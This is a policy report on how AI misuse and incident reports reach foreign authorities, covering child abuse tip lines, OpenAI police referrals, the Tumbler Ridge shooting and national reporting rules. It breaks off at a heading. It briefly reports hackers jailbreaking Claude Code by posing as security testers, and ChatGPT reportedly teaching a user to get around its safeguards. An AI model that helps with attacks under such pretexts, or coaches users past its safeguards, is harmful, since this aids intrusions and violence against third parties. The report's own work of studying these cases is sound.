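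## How do reports of AI misuse reach another country's authorities?

When someone misuses an AI system, the company that runs it may be the only one that can see both the request and the account it came from.

Suppose a company in California discovers that a man in Italy is using its chatbot to plan an attack on a politician in Poland. The company can describe the case in a public threat report, with the names removed, or privately warn the politician. It can report the man to the police in the United States, Italy or Poland. It can also alert other AI companies, since he may try their chatbots once it bans him. American law mostly leaves these choices to the company.

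### The compulsory route for child abuse material

The main exception is child sexual abuse material. The law doesn't require American companies to search for it, but they must report any they become aware of on their services to the CyberTipline, which the non-profit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run since 1998. NCMEC then tries to locate the user and sends the report to the police responsible, as Pfefferkorn describes in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*.

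Most CyberTipline reports go abroad. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, it received 21.3 million reports that year. About 77% involved users outside the United States, 9% involved users inside it, and the rest had no known location. NCMEC has police partners in 170 countries and territories, and Interpol passes on reports to some countries that NCMEC can't reach directly. By comparison, FinCEN voluntarily sent only a few hundred disclosures to its foreign counterparts in a year. Child abuse reports are easier to route because an internet address usually points to a country, and the material is illegal almost everywhere.

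The REPORT Act of 2024 extended companies' duty to report to cover child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. Reports of trafficking rose by 323% in 2025 and reports of enticement by 158%. NCMEC credits the Act with exposing trafficking that companies had not previously reported. Companies could already report these offences voluntarily, so a rise this large suggests that the duty led them to report more, though some of the increase may reflect more crime.

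### How many AI-related reports could police use?

The CyberTipline received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* divides the 2025 reports into these groups:

| Type of report | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services reports with no actionable information | 1,100,000 |
| Users applying AI to an abuse file without a text prompt | 145,000 |
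| Too little information to tell how AI was involved | 133,000 |
| Users uploading a file and writing prompts to try to generate abuse material | 30,000 |
| Material that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |

The numbers are rounded and do not add up to exactly 1.5 million. About 182,000 reports (12%) concerned people who had AI-made abuse material or had tried to produce it. These reports are probably the most useful to police, though some may lack a name or location.

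Amazon's reports came from scanning data collected to train AI models, so they identified no offender or victim. The law requires companies to report such material when they find it, so these reports were not necessarily defensive reporting of the kind seen in banks. But they distort the trend, because AI-related reports rose 22-fold in 2025 with them included and about sixfold without them.

Companies also often fail to say that an image is AI-generated. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies labelled just over 11,000. Police need to know early whether an image is real, because a real photograph may show a child who is still in danger.

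### The Stanford study and what has changed

In April 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study of the CyberTipline based on dozens of interviews with technology companies, police and NCMEC. The Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* calls the system "enormously valuable" but concludes that police cannot accurately judge which reports to investigate first. According to HSToday's *Stanford Report Calls for Overhaul of Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, the number of reports often overwhelmed police, and many lacked the necessary detail.

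American privacy law can also restrict access to reported files. If a company doesn't state that an employee has looked at a file, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children generally can't open it, and American police may need a warrant to do so. A foreign police force may need to make a formal legal request to get missing details from the company.

*Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) describes several improvements made by the end of July 2024. The REPORT Act clarified the legal position of cloud companies that work for NCMEC, as the earlier study had recommended. NCMEC issued guidelines on reporting the newly covered crimes, and its software for sorting and forwarding reports is now available to police in eight languages.

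In 2025, more than 10% of reports from technology companies still didn't contain enough information for NCMEC to tell where the offence took place. Twelve companies had this problem in more than half of their reports. They included Amazon AI Services, xAI, the image-generation company Invoke AI and Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot service. NCMEC says reports from Amazon AI Services and xAI improved significantly in early 2026.

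### Telling the public, victims and other companies

For most other kinds of misuse, AI companies decide whom to tell. Anthropic reported a hacking campaign through several routes after detecting it in mid-September 2025. Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, against about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few. The hackers got the model to help by claiming that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences.

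Over about ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public in November, about two months after the first detection. Outsiders could check very little of its report, because Anthropic didn't name the victims or publish any internet addresses or file fingerprints that other organisations could look for on their own networks. The private warnings were therefore much more useful to their recipients than the public report was to everyone else.

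Public reports can be more useful when the misuse happens in public. The Record reported on 8 October 2026 that OpenAI had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The Russian operators had run a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. The Iranian operators had invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published nearly 100 articles under their names. Outsiders can examine such articles and documents, but they have to trust OpenAI about which accounts produced them. Some of the Russian claims had already spread widely enough for officials to deny them, so OpenAI's report did more to explain where the claims came from than to stop them.

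Reports of this kind can also help people recognise a crime that targets them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam that often targeted American men in their 40s who worked in medicine. The scammers approached them by replying to their social media posts about golf. A police force in another country could warn people about this method without knowing who was behind it. To make an arrest, it would need the account details that a public report leaves out.

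AI companies also share some information with each other. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an information-sharing agreement among its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers weaknesses in advanced AI models, threats to those models, threats from their misuse, and new abilities that could cause large-scale harm. For example, a member that finds a way to trick a model into helping with a biological weapon can warn the others before anyone tries the same trick on their models.

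The agreement is voluntary, so it has the same free-rider problem that arises when companies share information about cyberattacks. Members send warnings to other companies rather than to governments, and there is no public deadline for sending them. The Forum doesn't publish the warnings, which is sensible when they describe dangerous techniques, but it means outsiders can't judge how many members contribute or how quickly. Chinese developers were not members when the agreement began. An individual's threat to shoot people would probably fall outside the agreement's scope.

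### Referrals to the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The company gave no breakdown by country, no figure for earlier quarters and no count of arrests (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 but has not committed to including any of these figures.

OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of the year, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Based on quarterly averages, that is roughly 300 child abuse reports for every police referral. The law requires the child abuse reports, and software can recognise many known images automatically, whereas someone has to judge whether a threat is serious. The difference therefore does not show that OpenAI neglects threats.

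An AI company can report misuse to law enforcement in its own country, which then alerts authorities abroad. In June 2026, police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo arrested a 36-year-old man whom they accused of planning to kill his eight-year-old son to avoid paying child support. He had described the plan to ChatGPT. Correio Braziliense (2026) reported that OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says investigators received only his messages, without the chatbot's replies. If so, the report lacked information that a court would need to judge what he meant.

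The FBI also warned France about a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg, according to Particle News' *FBI flag of ChatGPT threat leads to RAID arrest in Strasbourg*. He had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. An elite police unit arrested him on 3 April and found no weapon. Prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He was sent to a psychiatric hospital.

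American law may help explain why reports take this route. The Stored Communications Act lets communications companies share the contents of messages with a "governmental entity" in an emergency that threatens life, but it defines that term to cover only American authorities. It's unsettled how far the Act applies to chatbot conversations, so a cautious company may prefer to let the FBI contact the foreign police. The FBI can also check the report, but the extra step takes time and the FBI may not treat a threat abroad as urgent.

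### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself. She killed her mother and half-brother at home, and five students and an education assistant at a school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's head of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote that an automated system had flagged the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had considered both a ban and a referral. She wrote that the reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI's policy then required for a referral. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

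OpenAI's staff apparently disagreed about the first account. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm campaigning on the case, so its claims warrant some caution. OpenAI denies that particular executives were involved in the decision, according to Jeong (2026), a South Korean lawyer who has written about the resulting lawsuits. Jeong notes that no court has yet established how specific the conversations were or whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

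The police already knew the attacker well. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian policy institute CIGI, describes several mental health calls to her home and more than one involuntary hospital stay. Officers had also removed guns from the household, but their lawful owner, who was not the attacker, had asked for them back. CIGI emphasises how much more local professionals knew than OpenAI did. This also means OpenAI's information could have been more valuable to the local police than to OpenAI, because the police could have combined it with what they knew about her and the guns.

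OpenAI began revising its referral criteria in the months before the attack, according to O'Leary. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company will consider a referral, and O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. After the attack, the company promised to keep strengthening the criteria with the Canadian government's help, to set up direct contacts with Canadian police so that reports would not have to go through the FBI, and to improve its detection of banned users who return.

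Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to publish their criteria, "if any", for notifying police of a risk of death or serious injury, along with statistics on the notifications they make (Osler, *Bill C-34 at a glance*, 2026). The statistics could show how often companies report, but a company with no criteria could presumably comply by saying so. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained that the bill doesn't require AI companies to report violent content to police (Fraser Valley Today, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

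Pressure on the government increased in September 2026, when British Columbia sued OpenAI in California and a journalist published conversations in which ChatGPT had reportedly taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards. Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law. On 1 December the government was still saying only that it was open to amending the bill, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*.

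### Should companies have to report dangerous users?

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a company that hosts users' content to promptly tell the authorities of the member states concerned if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It's uncertain whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content. The article doesn't require companies to tell authorities outside the EU.

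The main practical difficulty is that very few users are planning an attack. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 100 of them are discussing a real plan to kill someone. Software flags 90 of these 100, but it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, or about 100,000 people. Although the software correctly leaves 99.9% of harmless users unflagged, fewer than one in 1,000 of the people it flags is planning an attack.

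Human reviewers then decide whom to report. Under a strict rule, they might report half of the genuine planners and 0.1% of the harmless users whom the software flagged. A looser rule, or the fear of a fine, might lead them to report 80 of the planners and 5% of the harmless users.

| Rule | Planners reported | Harmless users reported | Share of reports that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 45 | 100 | 31% |
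| Loose | 80 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

The looser rule finds 35 more planners, but for each additional planner, 140 more harmless people are reported. Some of those people were writing crime novels or describing a violent fantasy they would never act on. OpenAI has warned that an unannounced police visit could distress a young person.

Supporters of a duty can reply that police do not have to treat every report alike. If local records show earlier violence or a seized weapon for half of the 80 planners but only 1% of the 5,000 harmless users, police who start with those people would have 90 names, of whom 40, or 44%, are planners. Only the local police are likely to have such records, so a report that reaches only the FBI is much less useful. The method also has drawbacks, because it directs more police attention at people with a history of mental illness, most of whom are harmless, and puts the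 other 40 planners lower on the list.

Emily Laidlaw, a Canadian expert in cybersecurity law, says reporting every suspicion is "just not workable", according to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). She thinks Canada could set a legal minimum for reporting, but that it might be similar to OpenAI's earlier policy, as 620 CKRM reported. In that case, the law might not have required a report about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. But a legal minimum would still apply to every company, including those with no policy, and a regulator could check whether companies followed it.

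### Privacy and data transfers

Many people tell chatbots things they would hide from their families, and some may stop if they think the police could read them. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, argues that reporting proposals threaten the constitutional rights to privacy and free expression (JCCF, 2026). Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, also objects to using online harms law to regulate chatbots (Geist, 2026). Bill C-34 exempts private messages between people on social media, but not conversations with a chatbot.

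One reply is that the largest companies already scan conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how software flags possible threats and trained staff then read them in context. A narrow duty to report would therefore change what happens to a few conversations that employees have already read. If the criteria were public, users would also know what might lead to a report.

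However, if a duty to report applies only once a company knows of a threat, companies could avoid it by not monitoring users. Jeong describes a similar problem with lawsuits, since a court may hold a company that checks conversations to a higher standard than one that doesn't. A duty to monitor would prevent companies from avoiding reports this way, but it would intrude much more on privacy. People planning an attack could also switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company can see what they write.

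A company may break privacy law by reporting a user, but may face negligence claims if it stays silent. Jeong explains that South Korean law lets a company give personal data to investigators without consent when there is an urgent threat to life, but a user could still dispute whether the threat was urgent enough. EU law also restricts sending personal data to countries with weaker protection, with exceptions that include important reasons of public interest. Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk of reporting with a safe harbour for companies that report a threat to life in good faith and send only the relevant messages. It should not protect a company that sends a user's whole history to avoid the work of selecting the relevant part.

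### When the recipient may abuse the report

A government could use mandatory reports of "dangerous" users to find dissidents, journalists or gay people. China's reporting duty for generative AI can already cover political speech. A government could abuse even a duty limited to violence by calling its peaceful opponents terrorists.

Governments can also ask companies for data directly. OpenAI received 75 requests for the contents of users' accounts in the second half of 2025, and 146 in the first half of 2026. It doesn't have to agree to all of them. OpenAI reports that in the second half of 2025 it disclosed data for 62 of the 75 content requests, but only one of the ten emergency requests. A company can refuse a request that looks abusive more easily than it can ignore a legal duty to report.

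The authorities may themselves be misusing the service. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and to influence operations, including a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). A law requiring OpenAI to report all misuse to the police where the user lived might have forced it to send some of those reports to the organisations involved.

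These dangers are a strong reason not to send every report automatically to the user's home country. They are a weaker reason not to warn the country where the intended victim lives, if the threat is specific and the report contains only what the police need to protect that person. The company would still have to decide whether to name the user, because a government that receives a name to prevent one attack can keep it for other purposes.

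## How do differing national rules lose or delay reports?

A report can fail to reach another country even when the company is honest and the recipient is trustworthy. Each country sets its own rules about what companies must report, when, to whom and in what form, and information can be lost wherever those rules are incompatible.

The United States has this problem within its own government. In 2022 Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to look for duplication among federal rules on reporting cyberattacks. DHS found 45 requirements in force across 22 agencies and seven more pending, according to IT Brew's *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex, federal report finds* (2023). Deadlines ranged from one hour to 60 days, and agencies' methods for submitting reports were often incompatible, according to *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident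 Reporting* (2023).

The rules differ partly because they have different purposes. HIPAA Journal explains that some protect national security or public safety, while others serve investors or protect privacy. A securities regulator wants to know what an attack will cost shareholders, while a cybersecurity agency wants the attacker's internet address. Merging all 52 rules would therefore also lose information that some agencies need. The 52 include only federal rules, so a company that operates in several countries has many more to follow.

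### Definitions that exclude different events

DHS found that agencies used "different language to define reportable cyber incidents", as TechTarget reports, and its first recommendation was a model definition for the whole federal government.

Even the basic definition of an AI incident varies. The AI Incident Database accepts events in which AI nearly caused harm, whereas the OECD's definition requires actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues also ask how to count a recurring failure. If a faulty update to one model harms 1,000 patients in 40 hospitals, one country might record a single incident, another 40 and a third 1,000.

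A narrow definition in country A can also leave officials there with no report to send to country B, even if B's law would have required one.

Governments can create a similar gap by handling AI failures through older reporting systems. Schwab and colleagues found AI reporting rules that rely on channels for cyberattacks, data breaches, financial crime or online safety, so an AI failure that involves none of these may go unreported. Israel has partly avoided this problem because its financial crime authority tells firms to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. This also lets officials pick out the AI-related reports later.

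### Deadlines that start at different times

A report's due date depends on both when the deadline period starts and how long it lasts. California gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, while New York will give them 72 hours from determining that one occurred. If a developer needs ten days after discovery to make that determination, its New York report is due on day 13, only two days before its California report.

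Many rules set no fixed deadline. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on reporting serious AI incidents in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and only six set a definite period. Two Indian cybersecurity guidelines allow six hours, a Brazilian rule for courts allows 72, and three EU instruments set staged deadlines. Most of the rest use words such as "promptly" or leave the period to a later decision. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the periods are not comparable. A deadline of "promptly" also makes it hard to prove that a company reported late or to measure how often companies report on time.

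Delays can also lead to the loss of evidence. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will require companies to keep logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may run out before anyone recognises an attack that built up gradually. If a foreign authority hears about such an attack in the seventh month, the company may already have deleted the logs.

### Reports that go to different authorities

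Two reports about the same weakness can go to different offices even within the EU. Suppose a developer sells a hiring tool based on its own general-purpose model, and another company builds a hiring tool on the same model. Once the postponed duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems begins, the developer will report to the EU's AI Office, while the other company will report to the national authority in the country where the incident happened.

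If both tools reject qualified applicants because of the same flaw in the model, each authority may at first see only one case. The national authority must notify the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, so the reports should eventually reach the same institution, where someone still has to connect them.

### A common form for banks

The most developed attempt to fix mismatched reports comes from finance, where a bank that suffers an outage in ten countries may have to describe it on ten different forms. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, recommended greater convergence in reporting in 2023 and published a common format, the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), in April 2025. The board tested the format on anonymised industry data before completing it, according to FSB (2025).

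BIS's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026) describes a reporting format with 87 items of information, 39 of them optional. The items cover who is reporting and to whom, what happened, how serious the effects were, and the cause and remedy. Each incident has a unique identifier, and the report states whether it is a first, intermediate or final account. Software can read the format, so an authority could compare reports from different countries without retyping them.

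FIRE standardises what a report contains but doesn't give countries a common reporting threshold or deadline. Regulators decide how much of it to adopt, "if they do at all" (A&O Shearman, *FSB publishes finalised format for FIRE framework*, 2025). Partial adoption can make reporting harder for a time. GFMA (2024), a trade association for large financial firms, warned that its members might have to keep their existing processes and build extra ones for the countries that adopt FIRE.

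Singapore and Britain have moved towards adopting FIRE. Singapore's financial regulator has added key elements of FIRE to its reporting template, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS issues circular on financial institution incident reporting* (2026). In March 2026 Britain's three financial regulators published rules that align with FIRE. The banking regulator removed some of the proposed fields and replaced three proposed reports with one form that firms complete in stages, according to the PRA's *PS7/26* (2026).

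From 18 March 2027, a British firm will make one submission whichever regulator needs it, according to the FCA's *PS26/2* (2026). The regulators' interests still differ. On the shared form, a firm must select its reason for reporting, and the options include harm to consumers, a threat to financial stability and the protection of insurance policyholders (FCA). The regulators expect most firms to report within 24 hours, but payment companies have four hours, according to Pinsent Masons.

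Regulators have so far adopted FIRE by changing their forms and rules. It is too early to say whether reports will arrive sooner or contain more useful information. The British rules have not yet taken effect, and the FSB plans to review countries' experience at a workshop in 2027.

### Europe's planned single entry point

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies submit one report to cover several EU laws. The proposal is part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Companies would report through a single entry point run by the cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the system would send the relevant parts to the authorities responsible for cybersecurity, data protection and the digital resilience of banks.

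The entry point isn't operating yet, and the proposal allows 18 months to set it up after the law takes effect. The proposal also leaves most of the separate thresholds in place, so a company would still have to work out which laws apply to an incident. It doesn't include reports under the AI Act, so if a cyberattack made an AI system cause serious harm, the company might report the attack through the entry point and the harm through another route.

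### What should an AI incident report contain?

In 2025, the OECD published a proposed common framework for AI incidents, with 29 criteria for describing an event. It is intended as a global benchmark for different countries and industries. A government can use it without changing its law on which incidents companies must report, much as a financial regulator can use FIRE.

Sidhu and colleagues compare the OECD's framework with the European Commission's draft reporting template and a proposal from CSET, the Georgetown research centre. All three cover the main types of harm and are meant to measure its severity, but they differ on much else.

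| Subject | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Database number, serial number and software version | How people were using it, how autonomous it was, and whether several systems interacted | Technical documents about the model, system and data |
| The cause | What went wrong and the likely cause, with the root cause in the final report | Whether AI was the direct cause or a contributing factor, with categories such as misuse and human error | Detailed categories from the start |
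| The harm | Mainly effects on users | Effects on a wider range of groups, such as children, businesses and trade unions | Also how often the harm occurs and whether anyone can remedy it |

These differences can hide that two reports describe the same problem. In the hiring tool example, the users are employers, so a form that focuses on users may collect little information about the applicants who lost a chance at a job. A serial number helps a regulator find a faulty product, but it may not help a foreign regulator whose companies use the same model in a different product.

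The Commission's template includes an end date without defining it, so one company might give the day it repaired the system and another the day the harm stopped. If a patient suffered from a wrong prescription for a month after the repair, the two dates would be a month apart. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that companies mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, so that a recipient doesn't mistake a guess for a measurement.

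Much of the disagreement may come from a lack of consensus about what reports are for. A first warning needs only enough detail for someone to decide whether to investigate, whereas a researcher looking for causes needs much more. A long compulsory form could delay the warning, while a short one could leave the researcher with little to study. Reporting in stages eases this conflict, as long as someone sends the later reports to every country that received the first.

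### Legal limits on passing AI reports abroad

Confidentiality rules can stop a complete, timely report from being shared with another country. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the European Commission and EU countries to exchange confidential information with a foreign regulator where necessary, if an arrangement with that regulator adequately protects it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that European officials could use this article to share with American regulators what they learn from incident reports.

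The article allows officials to share but doesn't require them to. Without a suitable arrangement, they can't use it to send confidential details to another country, though they could still send a general warning without them. Such a warning might be enough to tell hospitals to switch off an AI agent, but it probably wouldn't help an investigator find out what the agent did.

California's SB 53 has a narrower list of recipients. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general can share incident reports with the federal government and with California's governor, legislators and relevant agencies. LawAI considers it only arguable that they may share reports with other states. The recipients it lists don't include foreign governments or other developers whose models might have the same weakness. If a Californian developer reported that its agent had endangered patients in Australia,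 the state's clearest legal way to alert the Australian government would be through the federal government, which SB 53 doesn't require to pass the report on.

According to LawAI, California also has no authority to share large developers' summaries of the risks from models they use internally. LawAI has proposed amendments that would let California share reports with other states and send confidential alerts to developers exposed to the same weakness. Its proposals don't mention foreign governments.

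Some of these limits have good reasons. A report may describe an unrepaired weakness, and companies may write less if they expect it to be shared widely. FIRE's designers also emphasise confidentiality but leave the security measures to each authority, so a government can't assume that a foreign recipient will protect a report as well as it would.

### Missing channels and duplicate reports

Some countries have no obvious office to receive a report. Schwab and colleagues found that eight of the twenty jurisdictions they studied had no provision for reporting serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. A foreign government can still write to a ministry or cybersecurity agency there. But as Australia's public inbox for security flaws showed, a message can be delayed for days if the people who receive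 it have no procedure for handling it.

Other incidents produce duplicate reports. After an attack by an AI agent, the developer, the victim and a cloud provider might each report to a different country. If three countries each hold 20 reports about the same model, there could have been anywhere from 20 to 60 incidents. Counting every report as a separate incident could make the model look three times as dangerous as it is, while merging reports too readily could hide a second failure.

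Matching reports from different countries requires common labels. Cybersecurity has a public numbering system for software flaws, so a researcher in Japan and a company in Brazil can tell when they mean the same one. AI incidents have no equivalent system. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, point out that the public AI incident databases use different definitions and no common data structure, which makes their records hard to combine.

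Sidhu and colleagues propose that the authority receiving a first report give it a number for the company to use in its follow-up reports. This would link together the reports that one company sends to one authority. To match reports across borders, authorities would also have to exchange their numbers or agree on a shared one. Schwab and colleagues found no institution in their sample responsible for combining reports about different companies' models, so a failure that affects several models might appear in several countries' files without anyone noticing the pattern.

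### How the losses and delays add up

Moderate losses at each step can combine into a large one. Suppose companies notice 100 incidents that another country needs to know about. Under a shared rule, every country uses the same definition, form and permission to share, whereas under unaligned rules each has its own.

| Step | Share that passes: shared rule | Share that passes: unaligned rules | Delay: shared rule | Delay: unaligned rules |
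|---|---|---|---|---|
| The incident meets the legal definition | 80% | 50% | 2 days | 7 days |
| The company reports it to the right authority | 90% | 80% | 3 days | 15 days |
| The authority sends the report abroad | 90% | 40% | 2 days | 30 days |
| The recipient can understand and use it | 90% | 75% | 1 day | 8 days |

Under the shared rule, the number of useful warnings is

100 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 58,

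and they take 8 days. Under the unaligned rules it is

100 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 12,

and they take 60 days.

Now suppose that governments fix only one step, bringing it up to the standard of the shared rule.

| Step that governments fix | Useful warnings | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 60 days |
| Definition | 19 | 55 days |
| Report to the right authority | 14 | 48 days |
| Sending the report abroad | 27 | 32 days |
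| Use by the recipient | 14 | 53 days |

Sending reports abroad matters most in this example, because fixing that step more than doubles the share that passes. But if the unaligned definitions admitted only 20% of incidents and authorities sent 80% of reports abroad, fixing the definition would quadruple the number of warnings, while fixing the sharing step would increase it by only an eighth. California may be closer to this second case, since state officials said that even the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold.

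The steps may also affect each other. A wider definition would cover 30 more incidents, but these might be minor ones that officials seldom send abroad. If officials sent only 10% of the extra reports, widening the definition would raise the number of warnings from 12 to about 14, instead of 19. Easier sharing could also lead companies to file fewer reports, if they disliked foreign governments reading them. If the proportion they filed fell from 80% to 60%, fixing the sharing step would produce 20 warnings instead of 27.

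Adding up the delays is accurate only if each step starts after the previous one has finished. Officials could save time by asking for permission to share a report while the company is still completing it.

### When overlapping rules help

Differing rules can also catch events that a single rule would miss. The EU's AI Office received a report of the Hugging Face breach, although California's law apparently didn't require one. If every government had used California's definition, perhaps none would have received a formal report.

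Suppose that two countries' rules each capture half of all incidents. Together they capture 75% if they miss incidents independently of each other, but only 50% if their definitions are identical and companies apply them in the same way. New York uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as California, so New York's regulators are unlikely to learn of an event that California misses.

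Two reports on the same event can also contain different facts. When a major technology supplier to British banks fails, the PRA expects reports from both the supplier and the affected banks, because each will know things the other doesn't.

Common rules can also define a reportable incident narrowly. When British firms asked whether they should report near misses, the FCA and the PRA both said no. This spares firms some work and removes a difference between the regulators, but neither will routinely hear about failures that nearly disrupted a bank.

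Overlapping rules help only where they have different gaps. The AI Office had received no formal report of the RubyGems attack by mid-September, and the attack probably didn't meet California's reporting threshold. Overlap also takes up companies' time and produces duplicate reports, although common forms and identifiers reduce both problems. Regulators that adopt FIRE can keep their own reasons for requiring a report while receiving much of the information in the same format.

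## Should countries be obliged to share AI reports with each other?

No treaty requires a government to tell another government about an AI incident. Some EU laws make member states inform each other, but sharing between the EU, the United States, China and the rest of the world is voluntary. After the breaches of summer 2026, governments and companies promised or proposed to share more.

### What governments promised

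On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called on governments to strengthen transparency, including through "shared reporting of serious safety incidents", and asked UN members to explore creating an international institution for AI. The signatories included Australia, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States or China.

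Those two countries were already negotiating with each other. On 20 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). Five days later, the White House announced that the two countries would "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government's statement used almost the same words but referred to "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The agreed wording does not define an incident or set a deadline.

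On 10 November, Bessent said that if one country's models were involved in a serious incident, its government could use the planned channel to warn the other country quickly (Mercer, 2026, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*). The two governments were still developing it two days later, according to EconoTimes (2026, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*). Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

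Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made a more detailed proposal at an online leaders' meeting on 28 October. He suggested that interested countries start a voluntary pilot by agreeing on categories of incident and what information to share, then explore ways to exchange it securely. The pilot would include near misses and reports from businesses and governments that use AI, since most knowledge about the safety of advanced models now comes from their developers (AsiaOne, 2026, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*). Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, promised further talks among experts but set no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

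On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), saying they were "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The declaration's more specific wording is weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious incidents and warning signs of serious harm. They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

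France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom signed the Paris Declaration, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States did not sign, although Bessent joined the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration "lacks teeth" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

None of these statements creates a legal duty to report, and a government that ignored them would face criticism at most. The two governments with the most to report have made commitments only to each other.

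### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI published its own proposal on 21 September. It wants the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards for advanced AI, with help from the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up. The standards would include common severity levels for incidents and common ways to track and report them. National governments would decide "whether and how" to put them into law (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). An OpenAI official told Axios that the standards should cover incidents during testing as well as in the real world (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks*).

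OpenAI had already called for mandatory safety rules within the United States and said that "compatible international standards" would be necessary, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Its position is therefore closer to supporting a domestic duty than a duty between countries. Whichever system governments choose, common severity levels would still help officials tell how seriously their counterparts in another country had taken an event.

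### The case for a duty

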